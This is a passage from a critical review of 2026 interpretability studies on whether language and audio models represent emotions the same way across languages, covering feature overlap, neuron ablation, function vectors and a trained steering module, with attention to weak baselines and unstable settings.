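The method also has no step that removes features unrelated to emotion. It can select a feature that responds to any adjective, or to any word on its own, as easily as one that responds to joy. The 26 English sets would contain about 33,000 features if none overlapped, but they contain only 8,249 distinct features, so each feature belongs to the sets of about four emotions on average. Some of the shared features may represent something broad but relevant, such as unpleasantness, while others may have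 little to do with emotion.

In the merged spaces, a feature counts as shared even if it is active on words for different emotions in the two languages, such as an English word for boredom and a Chinese word for awe. For matching emotions, the overlap is 485 features, or 38 percent of the average English set.

That is well above the about 105 that random sets of this size would share, but random sets are a weak baseline because features active on nearly every word would turn up in any two lists. A fairer baseline would be the overlap between mismatched emotions, such as English joy and Chinese anger, or between English and Chinese words for furniture. However, imperfect translations may have lowered the overlap. The Chinese label for "entrapment" is the ordinary noun for a trap, and the one for "disgust" is closer to "fed up".

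The proportion of English emotion features shared with Chinese also depends on the size of the dictionary, even within one layer of one model. With 131,072 features at the same layer, the English space has 17,252 features and shares only 6,854 of them with Chinese, or 40 percent. (A supplementary table labels this dictionary "32k", but the methods section gives the larger size, and with 32,768 features the overlap would be below chance.) In Llama's layer 7, the larger dictionary reduces the shared proportion of the English space from 74 to 53 percent. A larger dictionary may split one general feature into several narrower ones, some of them specific to a language.

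For their steering experiments, Wu and colleagues reduced the 986 features in the English "fear" set to 45 that contributed strongly and specifically to fear. In Llama, the equivalent lists for six basic emotions averaged about four features each. The published overlap figures cover only the full sets. Comparing the shorter lists between English and Chinese would test feature sharing much better.

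### Predicting how people rate words

Wu and colleagues then tested whether the shared features contain information about emotion. They used existing valence and arousal ratings for 13,915 English words and 11,310 Chinese words. They recorded the feature activations for each word, then trained a regression model made of many small decision trees to predict the human ratings from those activations. They trained on four-fifths of the words and tested on the rest, repeating this five times so that every word was tested once.

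They repeated this with three groups of features: the whole dictionary, the features in both emotion spaces, and the features in neither. To test transfer between languages, they trained the regression model on English and applied it unchanged to Chinese, and the other way round. They tried three depths and two dictionary sizes in each language model.

The shared features predicted the ratings about as well as the whole dictionary and clearly better than the outside features. Predictions were better within a language than across languages, and better for valence than for arousal. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, but they showed the correlations only in a bar chart, without the values. Their threshold for statistical significance was no higher than 0.01, so a significant correlation could still be far too small to be useful.

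The outside features are a weak control because they are, by definition, inactive on all of the selected emotion words. Many of the 5,850 outside features at layer 9 of Gemma may be inactive on almost any single word, because they respond to computer code, punctuation or patterns that appear only in longer passages. A regression model can't learn anything from a feature that is always zero. Reporting how often the outside features were active on the rated words would show whether this is a problem. A stronger control would use features that are active just as often, but on non-emotional words.

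The comparison between the shared features and the whole dictionary is more informative. At layer 9, the dictionary also includes 2,587 features found only in the English space and 2,285 found only in the Chinese one, but including them made no significant difference to predictions of valence and arousal. The features specific to one language therefore seem to add little to the shared ones. They might still predict the ratings well by themselves, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

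The cross-language predictions are the study's best evidence for a shared representation. If a rule learned from English features also works on Chinese words, some features must vary with pleasantness in a similar way in both languages. But the test used only words that appear in both sets of ratings, and it is unclear from the methods section whether the rule could be trained on an English word and tested on its Chinese translation. If so, the rule could have linked a "funeral" feature to low pleasantness and applied this to the Chinese word for funeral. That would show a shared concept of funerals but not a shared representation of unpleasantness.

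The drop in accuracy between languages is also hard to interpret without knowing how closely human ratings in the two languages agree. If English and Chinese speakers rate the same concept differently, even a perfect model of the English ratings would mispredict the Chinese ones. The correlation between the two sets of human ratings would give a ceiling for the model's accuracy across languages. Arousal probably has a lower ceiling than valence even within one language, because people agree less about it.

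Two other results show that emotion is readable in each language separately. At layer 9 of Gemma, a simple classifier identified which of the 26 emotions a word belonged to with an accuracy of 0.68 in both English and Chinese, compared with about 0.04 for guessing. Part of this accuracy comes from choosing words for their similarity to the label. Wu and colleagues also compressed the features into three dimensions, all of which correlated with valence and arousal ratings in both languages. But they trained the compression with the emotion labels, which already separate pleasant words from unpleasant ones, so the correlations aren't independent evidence that the model organises emotion this way.

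*Decoding and controlling emotion in LLMs through human-aligned representational geometry* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, journal version) describes its results as "a shared basis for cross-linguistic affective semantics". That is reasonable if it means that some of the same features help to predict valence in English and Chinese. The feature counts don't support the stronger claim that each emotion has its own set of features common to both languages. Both languages have plenty of training data, so the study has little bearing on lower-resource ones.

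### Individual neurons in XLM-R

In *Lost in Activations*, Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026) examined XLM-R, an older kind of model, in Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian. XLM-R was trained on text in 100 languages. It is an encoder, which represents a text without writing a continuation. To classify emotions, they used a version fine-tuned on English sentences with six labels (neutral, joy, love, anger, fear and sadness).

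Singh and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the 768 numbers in the second-to-last layer's hidden state itself. They took this hidden state at the marker that opens each input, the position the classifier reads to choose a label. They rescaled the activations within each language, then averaged them for every combination of language and emotion.

To find emotion-sensitive neurons, researchers selected those whose average activation varied most across the six emotion labels. They called a neuron polyglot if its activation for an emotion exceeded 0.5 in all four languages, and monolingual if it was highly active in only one. About 15 percent of the emotion-sensitive neurons were polyglot, 35 percent were monolingual, and the rest were only weakly active. Polyglot neurons were more common for fear and joy than for love.

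The overall patterns of activation are very similar across languages, although these percentages suggest limited sharing. The neurons' average activations correlated at 0.94 for Dutch and Slovenian, 0.90 for Dutch and Japanese, 0.84 for Arabic and Slovenian, and 0.77 for Arabic and Dutch.

A strict cut-off can produce both results at once. For example, four neurons could have activations for sadness of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 in one language, and 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 in another. With a cut-off of 0.5, none would be polyglot neurons because none exceeds it in both languages, yet the cosine similarity between the two lists would be 0.92. The correlations also lack a baseline of mismatched emotions, such as Dutch anger compared with Slovenian joy.

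The model has 111 monolingual neurons for Arabic, 98 for Japanese and only 13 for Slovenian. Singh and colleagues describe Slovenian as a low-resource language that resembles English and conclude that the model relies on its language-independent representations for Slovenian.

The choice of languages is a simpler explanation. The Slovenian pattern is so close to the Dutch one that a neuron highly active in Slovenian is usually active in Dutch too, so it doesn't count as monolingual. Adding another Slavic language would probably lower Slovenian's count further, even if the model handled Slovenian in the same way. Arabic has no close relative among the four languages, so it was likely to have more monolingual neurons.

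The English-trained classifier transfers to the other languages, but not very well. Its macro-F1 is 0.44 in Slovenian, 0.43 in Dutch, 0.42 in Japanese and 0.35 in Arabic. Macro-F1 is the average, over the six labels, of a score that is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect classifier would score 1. Arabic has both the lowest score and the weakest published correlations with other languages. This fits the idea that transfer depends on similar activation patterns, but four languages are too few to test it.

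Fine-tuning may also have made the neurons match more closely across languages. It trained the model to sort English sentences into six labels, and the model then used the same weights for every language. Singh and colleagues did not switch any neurons off, so they can't say whether the polyglot neurons matter more than the monolingual ones for recognising emotion. They also did not test whether emotion neurons found in one language generalise to others, although later work cites the paper as evidence that they don't.

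### Emotion neurons in speech models

In *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) switched off neurons in models that accept speech recordings. In these recordings, pitch, loudness and timing can convey emotion along with the words. The same angry tone may be recognisable in several languages even when the angry words have nothing in common, so the results don't necessarily apply to text.

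The researchers tested four open models (Audio-Flamingo-3, Kimi-Audio, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B) on five labels: anger, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral. They used eight languages to find the neurons: English, Mandarin, Italian and Polish, plus the lower-resource Amharic, Moroccan Arabic, Bengali and Urdu. They held out French, German, Persian and Russian to test whether the neurons also worked in languages not used to select them.

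Here a neuron is a unit inside a layer that adds its own vector to the hidden state. Zhao and colleagues measured how often each neuron was active during speech expressing each emotion. They scored each neuron for the emotion with its highest activation rate by subtracting its second-highest rate. A neuron active 40 percent of the time in angry speech, 25 percent in happy speech and less in the rest scores 0.15 for anger and 0 for every other emotion. They used up to 50 correctly recognised recordings per emotion and language, and selected the 0.5 percent of neurons with the highest scores.

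The neurons selected in different languages overlapped little, though far more than chance would produce. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of shared neurons by the number of distinct neurons in the two sets combined. It was mostly below 0.10 and never above about 0.16. Two sets of 1,000 neurons with a coefficient of 0.10 would share about 180, whereas chance alone would give five.

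The score rankings also agreed to some extent between languages, with correlations mostly from 0.10 to 0.25 in Audio-Flamingo-3 and Kimi-Audio and up to about 0.6 in MiniCPM. Comparing two samples from different English recordings would have given a useful ceiling for the overlap. If the neurons selected from those samples also overlapped by only 20 or 30 percent, differences between languages would explain much less of the low overlap.

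### Pooling evidence from several languages

Zhao and colleagues tried three ways to combine the eight languages. One ranks each neuron by its weakest score in any language, which favours neurons that every language agrees on. Another adds up the activation counts from all the languages and scores the neurons on the total. The third takes a neuron's average score across languages, rescaled to make the languages comparable, and subtracts a penalty for inconsistency:

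combined score = average score − λ × standard deviation of the scores

With λ at 0.3, a neuron that scores 2 in each of three languages keeps its average of 2, while one that scores 5, 1 and 0 drops from an average of 2 to 1.35.

The researchers tested each set of neurons by setting the neurons' activations to zero and measuring the change in recognition. If switching off the anger neurons lowers accuracy on angry speech by 15 points, and switching off the neurons for other emotions lowers it by 3 points on average, the specific effect on anger is −12. The table gives this effect averaged over the emotions and languages, in percentage points. The pooled neurons are those chosen with the consistency penalty.

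| Model | Best set from one language | Pooled set | Pooled set, four new languages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | −5.8 (English) | −9.9 | −9.9 |
| Kimi-Audio | −13.7 (Urdu) | −17.6 | −19.3 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −7.6 (Mandarin) | −8.0 | −9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −7.0 (English) | −7.1 | −7.9 |

The pooled neurons have specific effects even in languages that weren't used to choose them. Their advantage over the best single-language set is large in Audio-Flamingo-3 and Kimi-Audio but negligible in Qwen. Pooling uses more recordings, but that probably doesn't explain the gain, because when the researchers used more English or Mandarin recordings, the effects levelled off after about 50.

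The reverse experiment, which increased the selected neurons' activations by half, gave similar results. In three models, amplifying the pooled neurons improved recognition of the target emotion more than amplifying any single-language set. In Qwen, amplifying the Mandarin neurons worked slightly better than amplifying the pooled ones (3.8 points against 3.5).

The consistency penalty contributes little to these effects, which were strongest with a small penalty, fell sharply once λ passed 1 and approached those of random neurons at about 3. Neurons chosen for agreement across every language did worse than the pooled set in all four models, although only slightly in Audio-Flamingo-3. In Qwen, switching them off had a small effect in the wrong direction. The best neurons are therefore selective on average across languages, but not necessarily in each one.

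Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much of the neurons' response to emotion is shared by all the languages. They split each neuron's activity into a baseline, a shift for each language, an emotion effect shared by all the languages, and an extra effect for each combination of language and emotion. The shared effect accounted for 30 percent of the emotion-related variation in Qwen, 43 percent in Audio-Flamingo-3, 52 percent in Kimi-Audio and 59 percent in MiniCPM.

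Sampling noise doesn't explain the language-specific part, because correcting for it changed the figures by 0.03 at most. The estimates cover only the 0.5 percent of neurons with the strongest average response in the pooled data, so the common part is probably smaller among all neurons.

### Results in the lower-resource languages

The four new languages in the pooled test are all outside the lower-resource group. In Amharic, Moroccan Arabic, Bengali and Urdu, the pooled neurons had the advantage that recordings in the same language had helped to select them. Neurons selected only from English speech give a cleaner test of transfer. This table averages the published switching-off effects for each language over the four models:

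| Language tested | Neurons from English | Neurons from the same language | Pooled neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | −7.5 | −6.9 | −12.1 |
| Moroccan Arabic | −8.1 | −3.1 | −9.4 |
| Bengali | −10.0 | −5.6 | −12.9 |
| Urdu | −9.9 | −9.5 | −13.1 |

On average, the English neurons have a larger effect in each of these languages than the neurons selected from that language. This is true in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and language. The result is surprising because the sets share so few neurons. It also means that pooling isn't necessary for transfer, although it usually strengthens the effect.

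One possible reason is that the models recognise some emotions so rarely in these recordings that there are few correct examples for identifying the neurons. MiniCPM, for instance, did not correctly recognise any fearful recordings in Moroccan Arabic during neuron selection. The neurons it uses for Moroccan Arabic may be much the same as those for English but harder to find.

Lower-resource languages can also supply good neurons. In Kimi-Audio, the set of neurons identified from Urdu had the largest average effect of any single-language set across the 12 languages. The Moroccan Arabic set had the smallest or nearly the smallest effect in every model. Removing one language from the pool, including a lower-resource one, usually weakened the effects, so each corpus seems to contribute something that the others don't.

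Some failures are not visible in the averages. In Qwen, the pooled neurons had a smaller effect on Bengali than the English neurons did (−4.1 against −5.5). In MiniCPM, the pooled neurons' effect on Moroccan Arabic was −1.8, but the model's accuracy in that language was 22 percent, barely above the 20 percent expected from guessing, so the intervention had little room to reduce it.

A more serious problem is that each language has only one corpus, and the corpora differ in whether people acted the emotions or expressed them naturally. Kimi-Audio identifies emotion correctly in 67 percent of the Bengali recordings but only 47 percent of the English ones, which come from podcasts. The model is unlikely to understand Bengali better than English. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that similarity between the languages' activation patterns followed the type of recording at least as closely as it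 followed how related the languages were. Some of the apparent difference between languages may therefore be a difference between acted and natural speech.

### Small overlap and similar geometry

Reichman and colleagues found high cosines between emotion centroids in the hidden state, which combines the contributions of all the neurons. An overlap score for the top 0.5 percent of neurons leaves out the rest. A neuron that narrowly misses the Urdu selection can still respond to anger in Urdu, and thousands of modest responses may together produce much the same direction as in English.

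This would also explain why English neurons affect Urdu speech. Another possibility is that the few neurons selected in both languages cause most of the effect. The weak effects of the neurons selected in all eight languages are evidence against this in three of the models, but not in Audio-Flamingo-3. Switching off only the English neurons that are missing from the Urdu set and testing on Urdu would test this possibility directly.

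So a small neuron overlap is evidence against the idea that each emotion has a compact set of dedicated neurons that the model uses in every language, but not against the weaker idea that languages share directions. We also can't tell from similar geometry which neurons produce it, since two different pairs of neurons gave the same shift in the toy model.

The English–Chinese feature study mainly supports the first of the four meanings of "universal", that emotion can be decoded in each language. Its cross-language predictions also show that at least part of the rule for predicting valence in English works in Chinese. The XLM-R correlations support the claim that emotion directions are similar across languages, in a model fine-tuned to recognise emotion. The speech experiments support the claim that one intervention can work in several languages, at least for recognising emotion from a voice.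 None of the three studies compares the distances between emotions.

Switching off the neurons that carry an emotion in English is a stricter test of whether languages share neurons than adding an English emotion vector, because it removes the emotion in a second language only if the emotion depends on the same neurons there.

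## Whether an intervention works in more than one language

Even when emotion can be read in two languages, the same steering vector may not work in both. In the earlier toy model, the second language's direction from sad to happy, (1, 4), was at right angles to the English one, (4, −1). Adding the English vector moves a sad text in the second language from (0, 2) to (4, 1). Both points score 8 along the second language's direction, while its happy centroid, (1, 6), scores 25, so the text is no closer to happy than before.

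If an emotion direction found in English also works as an intervention in a second language, that is stronger evidence of a shared representation than a successful probe in each language. The English direction has to match the second language's direction well enough, and the later layers have to respond to the change much as they do in English.

An intervention can also succeed for reasons unrelated to emotion, because adding almost any vector changes a model's answers and some of the changes help by accident. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) tested whether vectors that represent a language could improve answers to maths problems in 12 languages. The average score was 65.87 with each language's own vector, 63.59 with the vector of its nearest language, and 62.10 with that of its farthest language. Random vectors of the same length scored 62.43, only about one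 point below the nearest language's vector.

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, 2026) and Reichman and colleagues both intervened on how models label emotion in several languages. Neither paper reports results for a random vector, so other evidence is needed to show what their interventions changed.

### Turning worked examples into a vector

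A model can often learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. Function vectors, which Eric Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024, are meant to capture the effect of those examples so that the model can do the task without them. Xue and colleagues built function vectors from examples in one language and used them on sentences in another.

The sentences come from SemEval-2025 Task 11, a research competition whose organisers released emotion labels for text in 28 languages. Each sentence can have one or more of the labels joy, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust, or none. The models are Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

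The method starts with attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each of these models has more than a thousand heads, and only some of them matter for learning from examples. To find them, the researchers use two versions of each prompt, a clean one with correct answers in its examples and a corrupted one with the answers shuffled. They record each head's average output at the last token of the clean prompts. Then they run the corrupted prompts, replace one head's output with its clean average, and measure how far this restores the right answer:

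average indirect effect = average over corrupted prompts of (probability of the right answer with the replacement − probability without it)

If the replacement raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.25 on one prompt and from 0.20 to 0.25 on another, the head's average indirect effect is 0.10. Xue and colleagues kept the 20 highest-scoring heads in Qwen and the top five in Llama.

Xue and colleagues ranked the heads on a simple task unrelated to emotion, in which the answer is a word from the prompt, because Todd and colleagues had found that the same heads serve many tasks. The ranking therefore can't show that emotion has heads of its own. Xue and colleagues also use this one ranking for every language. They report that the best number of heads is similar across languages, but they did not rank the heads separately in each language. A common set of heads is plausible, since *Focusing on Language*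 (2025) describes heads that contribute in every language tested, though not equally.

The second step uses emotion prompts, each with five labelled sentences in the source language followed by an unlabelled one. The function vector is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs at the last token:

function vector = sum over selected heads of (average output on emotion prompts)

Averaging over many prompts removes most of what is specific to any one sentence, including its emotion. A function vector should therefore push the model towards labelling whatever emotion a sentence expresses, whereas the steering vectors described earlier push it towards one emotion, such as happiness.

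Finally, the researchers add the function vector to the hidden state at the layers that contain the selected heads while the model reads a new sentence. In Qwen, the benefit levelled off after about six heads and was small when the heads came from only one or two layers. Xue and colleagues conclude that complex tasks need intervention at several layers. But using more layers also means adding the vector more times, so the improvement might come from the larger total change.

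### Results in five languages

The table gives Qwen's macro-F1 as a percentage when the prompt contains an instruction and the list of emotions but no worked examples. Rows are the vector's source languages, and columns are the languages of the sentences.

| Vector from | English | German | Chinese | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 36.4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 41.4 | 52.5 |
| English | 53.7 | 44.1 | 44.2 | 62.4 | 72.1 |
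| German | 50.5 | 41.9 | 43.3 | 60.3 | 70.7 |
| Chinese | 51.5 | 41.3 | 43.5 | 60.5 | 71.2 |
| Spanish | 54.4 | 42.9 | 43.9 | 62.8 | 72.4 |
| Russian | 52.1 | 43.0 | 43.6 | 62.3 | 74.5 |

The English vector raises the German score from 16.9 to 44.1 and the Chinese score from 18.4 to 44.2. The language a vector comes from makes very little difference. Averaged over the five target languages, Qwen scores 33.1 without a vector, 55.3 with a vector from the same language and 54.3 with one from another language. For English, German and Chinese, the best vector comes from a different language.

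The vectors work equally well because they are nearly the same. Their pairwise cosine similarity is between 0.94 and 0.96 in Qwen, and 0.85 and 0.93 in Llama. Xue and colleagues take this as support for a shared representation of the task.

In the published German test prompts, only the sentence to classify is in German. The instruction, the emotion labels and the heading before the answer are in English. If the German worked examples use the same template, the prompts in every language end with the same tokens and have the same English answers. The average outputs at that position could then be very similar even if the model represented emotion quite differently in German and English.

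The scoring also affects the size of the gains. Without worked examples, only the first token of the model's answer counts, so an answer that begins with "The" is marked wrong even if it then names the right emotion. With five German examples in its prompt and up to ten tokens for its answer, Qwen scores 64.1 in German, so 16.9 is far below what it can do. Much of the gain from the vector may come from getting the model to begin its answer with an emotion word.

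### Adding irrelevant labels

Xue and colleagues then made the task harder to infer from the prompt. The published German version lists three colours, four nations and the emotions, with "none" at the end of each list, and then gives the sentence. It omits the instruction that describes the task, so it doesn't indicate which list to choose from. Without a vector, Qwen scores 0.5 in German and 0.0 in Chinese, and it answers "yellow" for one sentence about fear.

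| Qwen with irrelevant labels | English | German | Chinese | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| English vector | 48.6 | 38.2 | 41.4 | 51.8 | 58.9 |

The English vector clearly changes what the model does in every language. The prompt doesn't indicate that the answer should be an emotion, and the vector can supply that indication without containing any information about which emotion a sentence expresses. The model still has to recognise fear in the German sentence, presumably with the ability it already has. The test therefore shows that a vector made from English examples can bring out emotion recognition in another language, but not that the model represents fear the same way in both languages.

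Llama's results also suggest that the answer format matters a lot. In all 25 combinations of vector and target language, Llama scores higher with the irrelevant labels than with the clear instruction. Even without a vector, its Russian score is 35.5 with the irrelevant labels and 21.9 with the instruction. The irrelevant labels are colours, which are unlikely to help Llama recognise emotion in Russian, but the prompt containing them is shorter, which may make Llama more likely to answer with a single word.

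In this test, the Russian vector scores highest in Llama for every target language. On English sentences it scores 47.6, compared with 40.9 for the English vector. If matching the vector's language to the sentence's mattered most, the English vector should score higher there. The Russian vector may simply be longer or less noisy, but Xue and colleagues do not report the vectors' lengths.

### Function vectors alongside worked examples

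Adding a function vector helps Qwen much less when the prompt already contains worked examples. With five examples in the source language, adding the vector from that language raises Qwen's score by an average of 2.6 points over the 25 language combinations, compared with about 21 points without examples. This is roughly what we would expect if the vector mainly conveys the task and its answer format.

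The gains with examples are also less consistent. Four of the 25 scores fall slightly, while the score for German sentences with English examples rises from 45.2 to 59.1. Xue and colleagues found that the model recognised joy more often and wrongly reported fear, sadness and surprise less often. The vector may therefore contain some information about individual labels as well as the task, or it may change how readily the model names each label.

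The English vector can partly replace worked examples. On German sentences, the vector alone gives 44.1 and five English examples give 45.2. On Russian sentences, the vector does better than the examples, with 72.1 against 65.9, but on English sentences it does worse, with 53.7 against 66.6.

Function vectors for other tasks can be similarly general. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) built one from examples of translating English into a single language. It also made correct translations into several other languages more likely, so it seems to convey "translate" more than "translate into this language". The emotion vectors could convey "name the emotion" in a similar way.

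Building a function vector from emotion examples with shuffled labels would help show what these vectors contain. The examples would keep the same set of labels and the same answer format, but would no longer match sentences to the right emotions. Xue and colleagues already shuffle labels when they select heads, so the comparison would take little extra work. If the shuffled vector worked as well as the original, the benefit would have to come from the task format.

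All five languages are well resourced, although the competition data cover 23 others. The results therefore give no direct evidence about lower-resource languages. If the vector relies on an ability the model already has, it will probably help least in languages where the model recognises emotion poorly.

### Training a network to change the perceived emotion

Reichman and colleagues tried to change which emotion a model detects in a text, so that it would label a cheerful text "sad", for example. They trained a small network to calculate a different shift for each hidden state, rather than adding a fixed vector.

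For each target emotion, they first chose the layers at which to intervene. They kept those where adding the emotion's centroid direction to texts that already expressed the emotion made them easier to distinguish from other texts. At each chosen layer, the module then does three things. It projects the hidden state h onto the top 40 directions of the emotional subspace, passes the resulting 40 numbers through a one-layer network g, and adds the network's output back to the hidden state:

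new hidden state = h + V g(Vᵀh)

Here V contains the 40 directions. The module can only move the hidden state within the emotional subspace, but it can move different texts in different directions. It could in principle learn one shift for English and another for Hindi, so success in both languages would not show that the same direction works for each.

One of the paper's comparisons suggests that a fixed direction might not have been enough. The network includes a GELU, a curved function that lets it do more than add up weighted inputs. Without the GELU, it can still learn to add a fixed vector, because its calculation includes a constant term. Yet it then failed in all three cases Reichman and colleagues tested, with success rates of 25.9, 11.0 and 1.3 percent. Training may have missed a fixed vector that would have worked, but these results don't support the claim that one exists.

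### What the training rewards

The module is trained on two goals at once, and its total loss is the sum of a penalty for each. The semantic loss limits how much the module changes the final layer's hidden state, from h to h′:

semantic loss = (1 − cosine(h, h′)) + γ × |h − h′| ÷ (|h| + |h′|)

The cosine term penalises a change of direction, and the second term penalises the size of the change. Both are meant to preserve the text's meaning.

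The other penalty rewards the model for predicting the target emotion word. It combines cross-entropy, a standard loss that falls as the right word becomes more probable, with a margin loss:

margin loss = max(0, m₁ − (log p(target) − log p(synonym))) + max(0, m₂ − (log p(synonym) − log p(other emotion)))

The first part is meant to make the target word somewhat more probable than its synonyms, and the second to make those synonyms much more probable than words for other emotions. The main experiments set the margins m₁ to 0.5 and m₂ to 10. With natural logarithms, a margin of 10 means that a synonym of "sad" should be about 22,000 times as probable as "happy".

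A trial counts as a success if the target label is the model's most probable answer. The module could achieve this by learning to make a word such as "sad" more probable whatever the text says, without changing how the model interprets the text. A small change to the final hidden state might be enough for that. Asking the steered model questions that do not involve emotion labels, such as whether a character is likely to cry, would help show whether its interpretation has changed too.

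### Whether this is transfer from English

The steering results show transfer between languages only if Reichman and colleagues trained the module in one language and tested it in another. The researchers do not say which languages they used for the training texts, prompts and emotion labels.

The subspace almost certainly comes from English text. The paper reports English readability scores for the synthetic rewrites but leaves those columns blank for Spanish, German, Italian and French. If Reichman and colleagues trained the module on the same rewrites, its results in other languages reflect transfer from English. They trained a separate module for each target emotion and do not mention separate modules for each dataset, which is consistent with training on those rewrites alone.

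But they could also have trained each emotion's module on a mixture of the human-written datasets. If so, a module's success in Hindi would show that the English subspace is useful for controlling Hindi labels, which is a weaker result than the transfer of a trained intervention. The language of the labels also matters, because a module that makes the English word "sad" more probable after a Hindi story has less to transfer than one that must make the Hindi word more probable.

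### Hindi compared with other datasets

In every dataset and all three models, the module raises the percentage of texts that receive the target label. The table gives this percentage before and after steering, averaged over nine target labels.

| Dataset | Llama | Ministral | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi stories | 7 → 67 | 11 → 46 | 11 → 66 |
| French texts for children | 8 → 92 | 11 → 94 | 11 → 97 |
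| German plays | 5 → 86 | 9 → 91 | 9 → 92 |
| English Reddit comments | 4 → 67 | 7 → 90 | 11 → 89 |

The starting figures are a poor measure of how well the models recognise emotion. If a model always chooses one of the nine labels, its nine rates add up to 100 percent and average about 11 percent, whether or not its choices are correct. Llama's rates before steering add up to only 63 percent for the Hindi stories and 39 percent for the Reddit comments, so its most probable answer was often not one of the nine labels.

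Hindi has the lowest result in OLMo 2 and Ministral, with a much larger gap in Ministral. In Llama, it ties with the English Reddit comments, where steering towards fear has no effect (8 percent before and after). A low success rate in Llama is therefore not specific to lower-resource languages. The other two models do well on the same comments, which makes it more likely that their lower Hindi results reflect something about Hindi or this collection of stories.

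The German plays make unusual genre alone a less convincing explanation. They are older and further from ordinary modern writing than the Hindi stories, and their distances fit the English layout less well, yet steering works on them in 86 to 92 percent of cases. This kind of control evidently doesn't require a close match in distances.

The models also initially label 40 to 52 percent of the Hindi texts neutral, compared with at most 20 percent of the French texts and 13 percent of the German plays. The Hindi stories may contain more neutral sentences, or the models may miss more of their emotion. In either case, the module has to change a "neutral" answer more often in Hindi.

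Averages over all the non-English datasets hide most of this. Llama's average success rate is 83 percent in English and 84 percent in the other languages, which suggests no loss outside English. In their limitations section, however, Reichman and colleagues report an average improvement of roughly 50 percentage points for Hindi, compared with more than 80 for the German plays. They conclude that the emotional structure remains usable in Hindi.

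### Which emotions are easiest to steer in Hindi

The abstract claims "especially strong control for basic emotions across languages". The conclusion names sadness, anger and fear as emotions that steer well even in low-resource settings, and describes control over envy and excitement as inconsistent, particularly in Hindi. The Hindi success rates, in percent, do not follow this pattern:

| Target label | Llama | Ministral | OLMo 2 |
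|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | 100 | 30 | 53 |
| Happy | 51 | 10 | 28 |
| Fear | 33 | 55 | 35 |
| Anger | 59 | 87 | 98 |
| Disgust | 83 | 43 | 94 |
| Surprise | 20 | 50 | 77 |
| Envy | 99 | 52 | 71 |
| Excitement | 58 | 10 | 45 |
| Neutral | 98 | 82 | 96 |

Steering Llama succeeds 99 percent of the time for envy but only 33 percent for fear and 20 percent for surprise. Averaged over the three models, the success rate is 56 percent both for the six basic emotions and for envy and excitement combined. The claim about excitement is fair, since all three models are difficult to steer towards it, but happiness is harder still.

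The difficult emotions also differ between models. The intervention for sadness works on every Hindi text in Llama but on fewer than a third in Ministral. These large differences suggest that the training of each module matters too. If the difficulty came only from Hindi having few words for an emotion, or from readers finding it ambiguous, the same emotions should be difficult in most models.

The high rate for envy may partly show how little the result depends on the text. Before steering, the three models label almost none of the Hindi stories as envious, so almost all of Llama's envy labels after steering must come from the module. This shows strong control over the label, but a module that only made the word "envy" more probable would produce the same figure.

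### How much depends on the settings

Reichman and colleagues tested how different settings affected three cases: sadness in the French texts, anger in CARER's English tweets, and fear in the Hindi stories. They chose these as examples of high, moderate and poor performance. The success rates match Llama's in the main results.

The margin between the target emotion and the others, m₂, has the clearest effect on Hindi:

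| Margin m₂ | Sad, French | Anger, English | Fear, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2 | 29.3 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 51.9 | 99.0 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 79.2 | 96.1 | 22.8 |
| 10 (main results) | 99.7 | 42.7 | 32.7 |
| 15 | 100 | 99.6 | 97.1 |
| 20 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 |

Doubling the margin from 10 to 20 raises the success rate for Hindi fear from 32.7 to 100 percent. Reichman and colleagues call 20 the best setting, but their main results use 10, so part of the gap between Hindi and the other languages may come from a margin that was too low for Hindi. The same change raises English anger from 42.7 to 100 percent, so the lower margin also limited at least one English result.

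The semantic loss may also have limited the intervention in Hindi. Removing the term that penalises the size of the change raises Hindi fear to 100 percent, and removing only the cosine term raises it to 76.3 percent. The Hindi texts may need a larger shift than the penalty allows, in which case the right direction may already have been available in Hindi. But weaker penalties are not always better, since removing the whole semantic loss lowers French sadness from 99.7 to 30.2 percent.

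Changing the number of directions in the subspace gives much less regular results. For Hindi fear, the success rate is 100 percent with two or three directions, 29.3 with five, 44.2 with ten, 22.2 with 15, 81.3 with 20, 6.3 with 25, 65.2 with 30 and 32.7 with the 40 used in the main experiments. The rate for English anger is just as unstable, at 2.4 percent with five directions, 99.6 with ten, 17.6 with 15 and 99.1 with 20.

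Adding directions gives the module more information and more freedom to move the hidden state, so there is no obvious reason for the success rate to collapse and recover repeatedly. Random variation in training is a likely cause. The paper reports only one run for each setting, so it is unclear how much the rates would vary between training runs. This also makes the effect of the margin less certain, although the Hindi rate rises fairly steadily as the margin grows.

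Reichman and colleagues recommend using 20 directions as the most stable choice. Using two scores higher in all three cases (99.8, 100 and 100 percent), but they consider that result fragile because similar numbers of directions do worse. The same objection applies to 20, since the intervention for fear in Hindi succeeds only 22.2 percent of the time with 15 directions and 6.3 percent with 25.

They also judged every setting on the same three cases. With so many settings and such variable results, some will reach nearly 100 percent on all three by luck. The improved Hindi figure is good evidence that the original 33 percent was not a fixed limit, but it is not good evidence that the better settings would work for other emotions in Hindi. Testing those settings on happiness and surprise, for instance, would show whether they close the gap more generally.

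### Changing a label and changing a text

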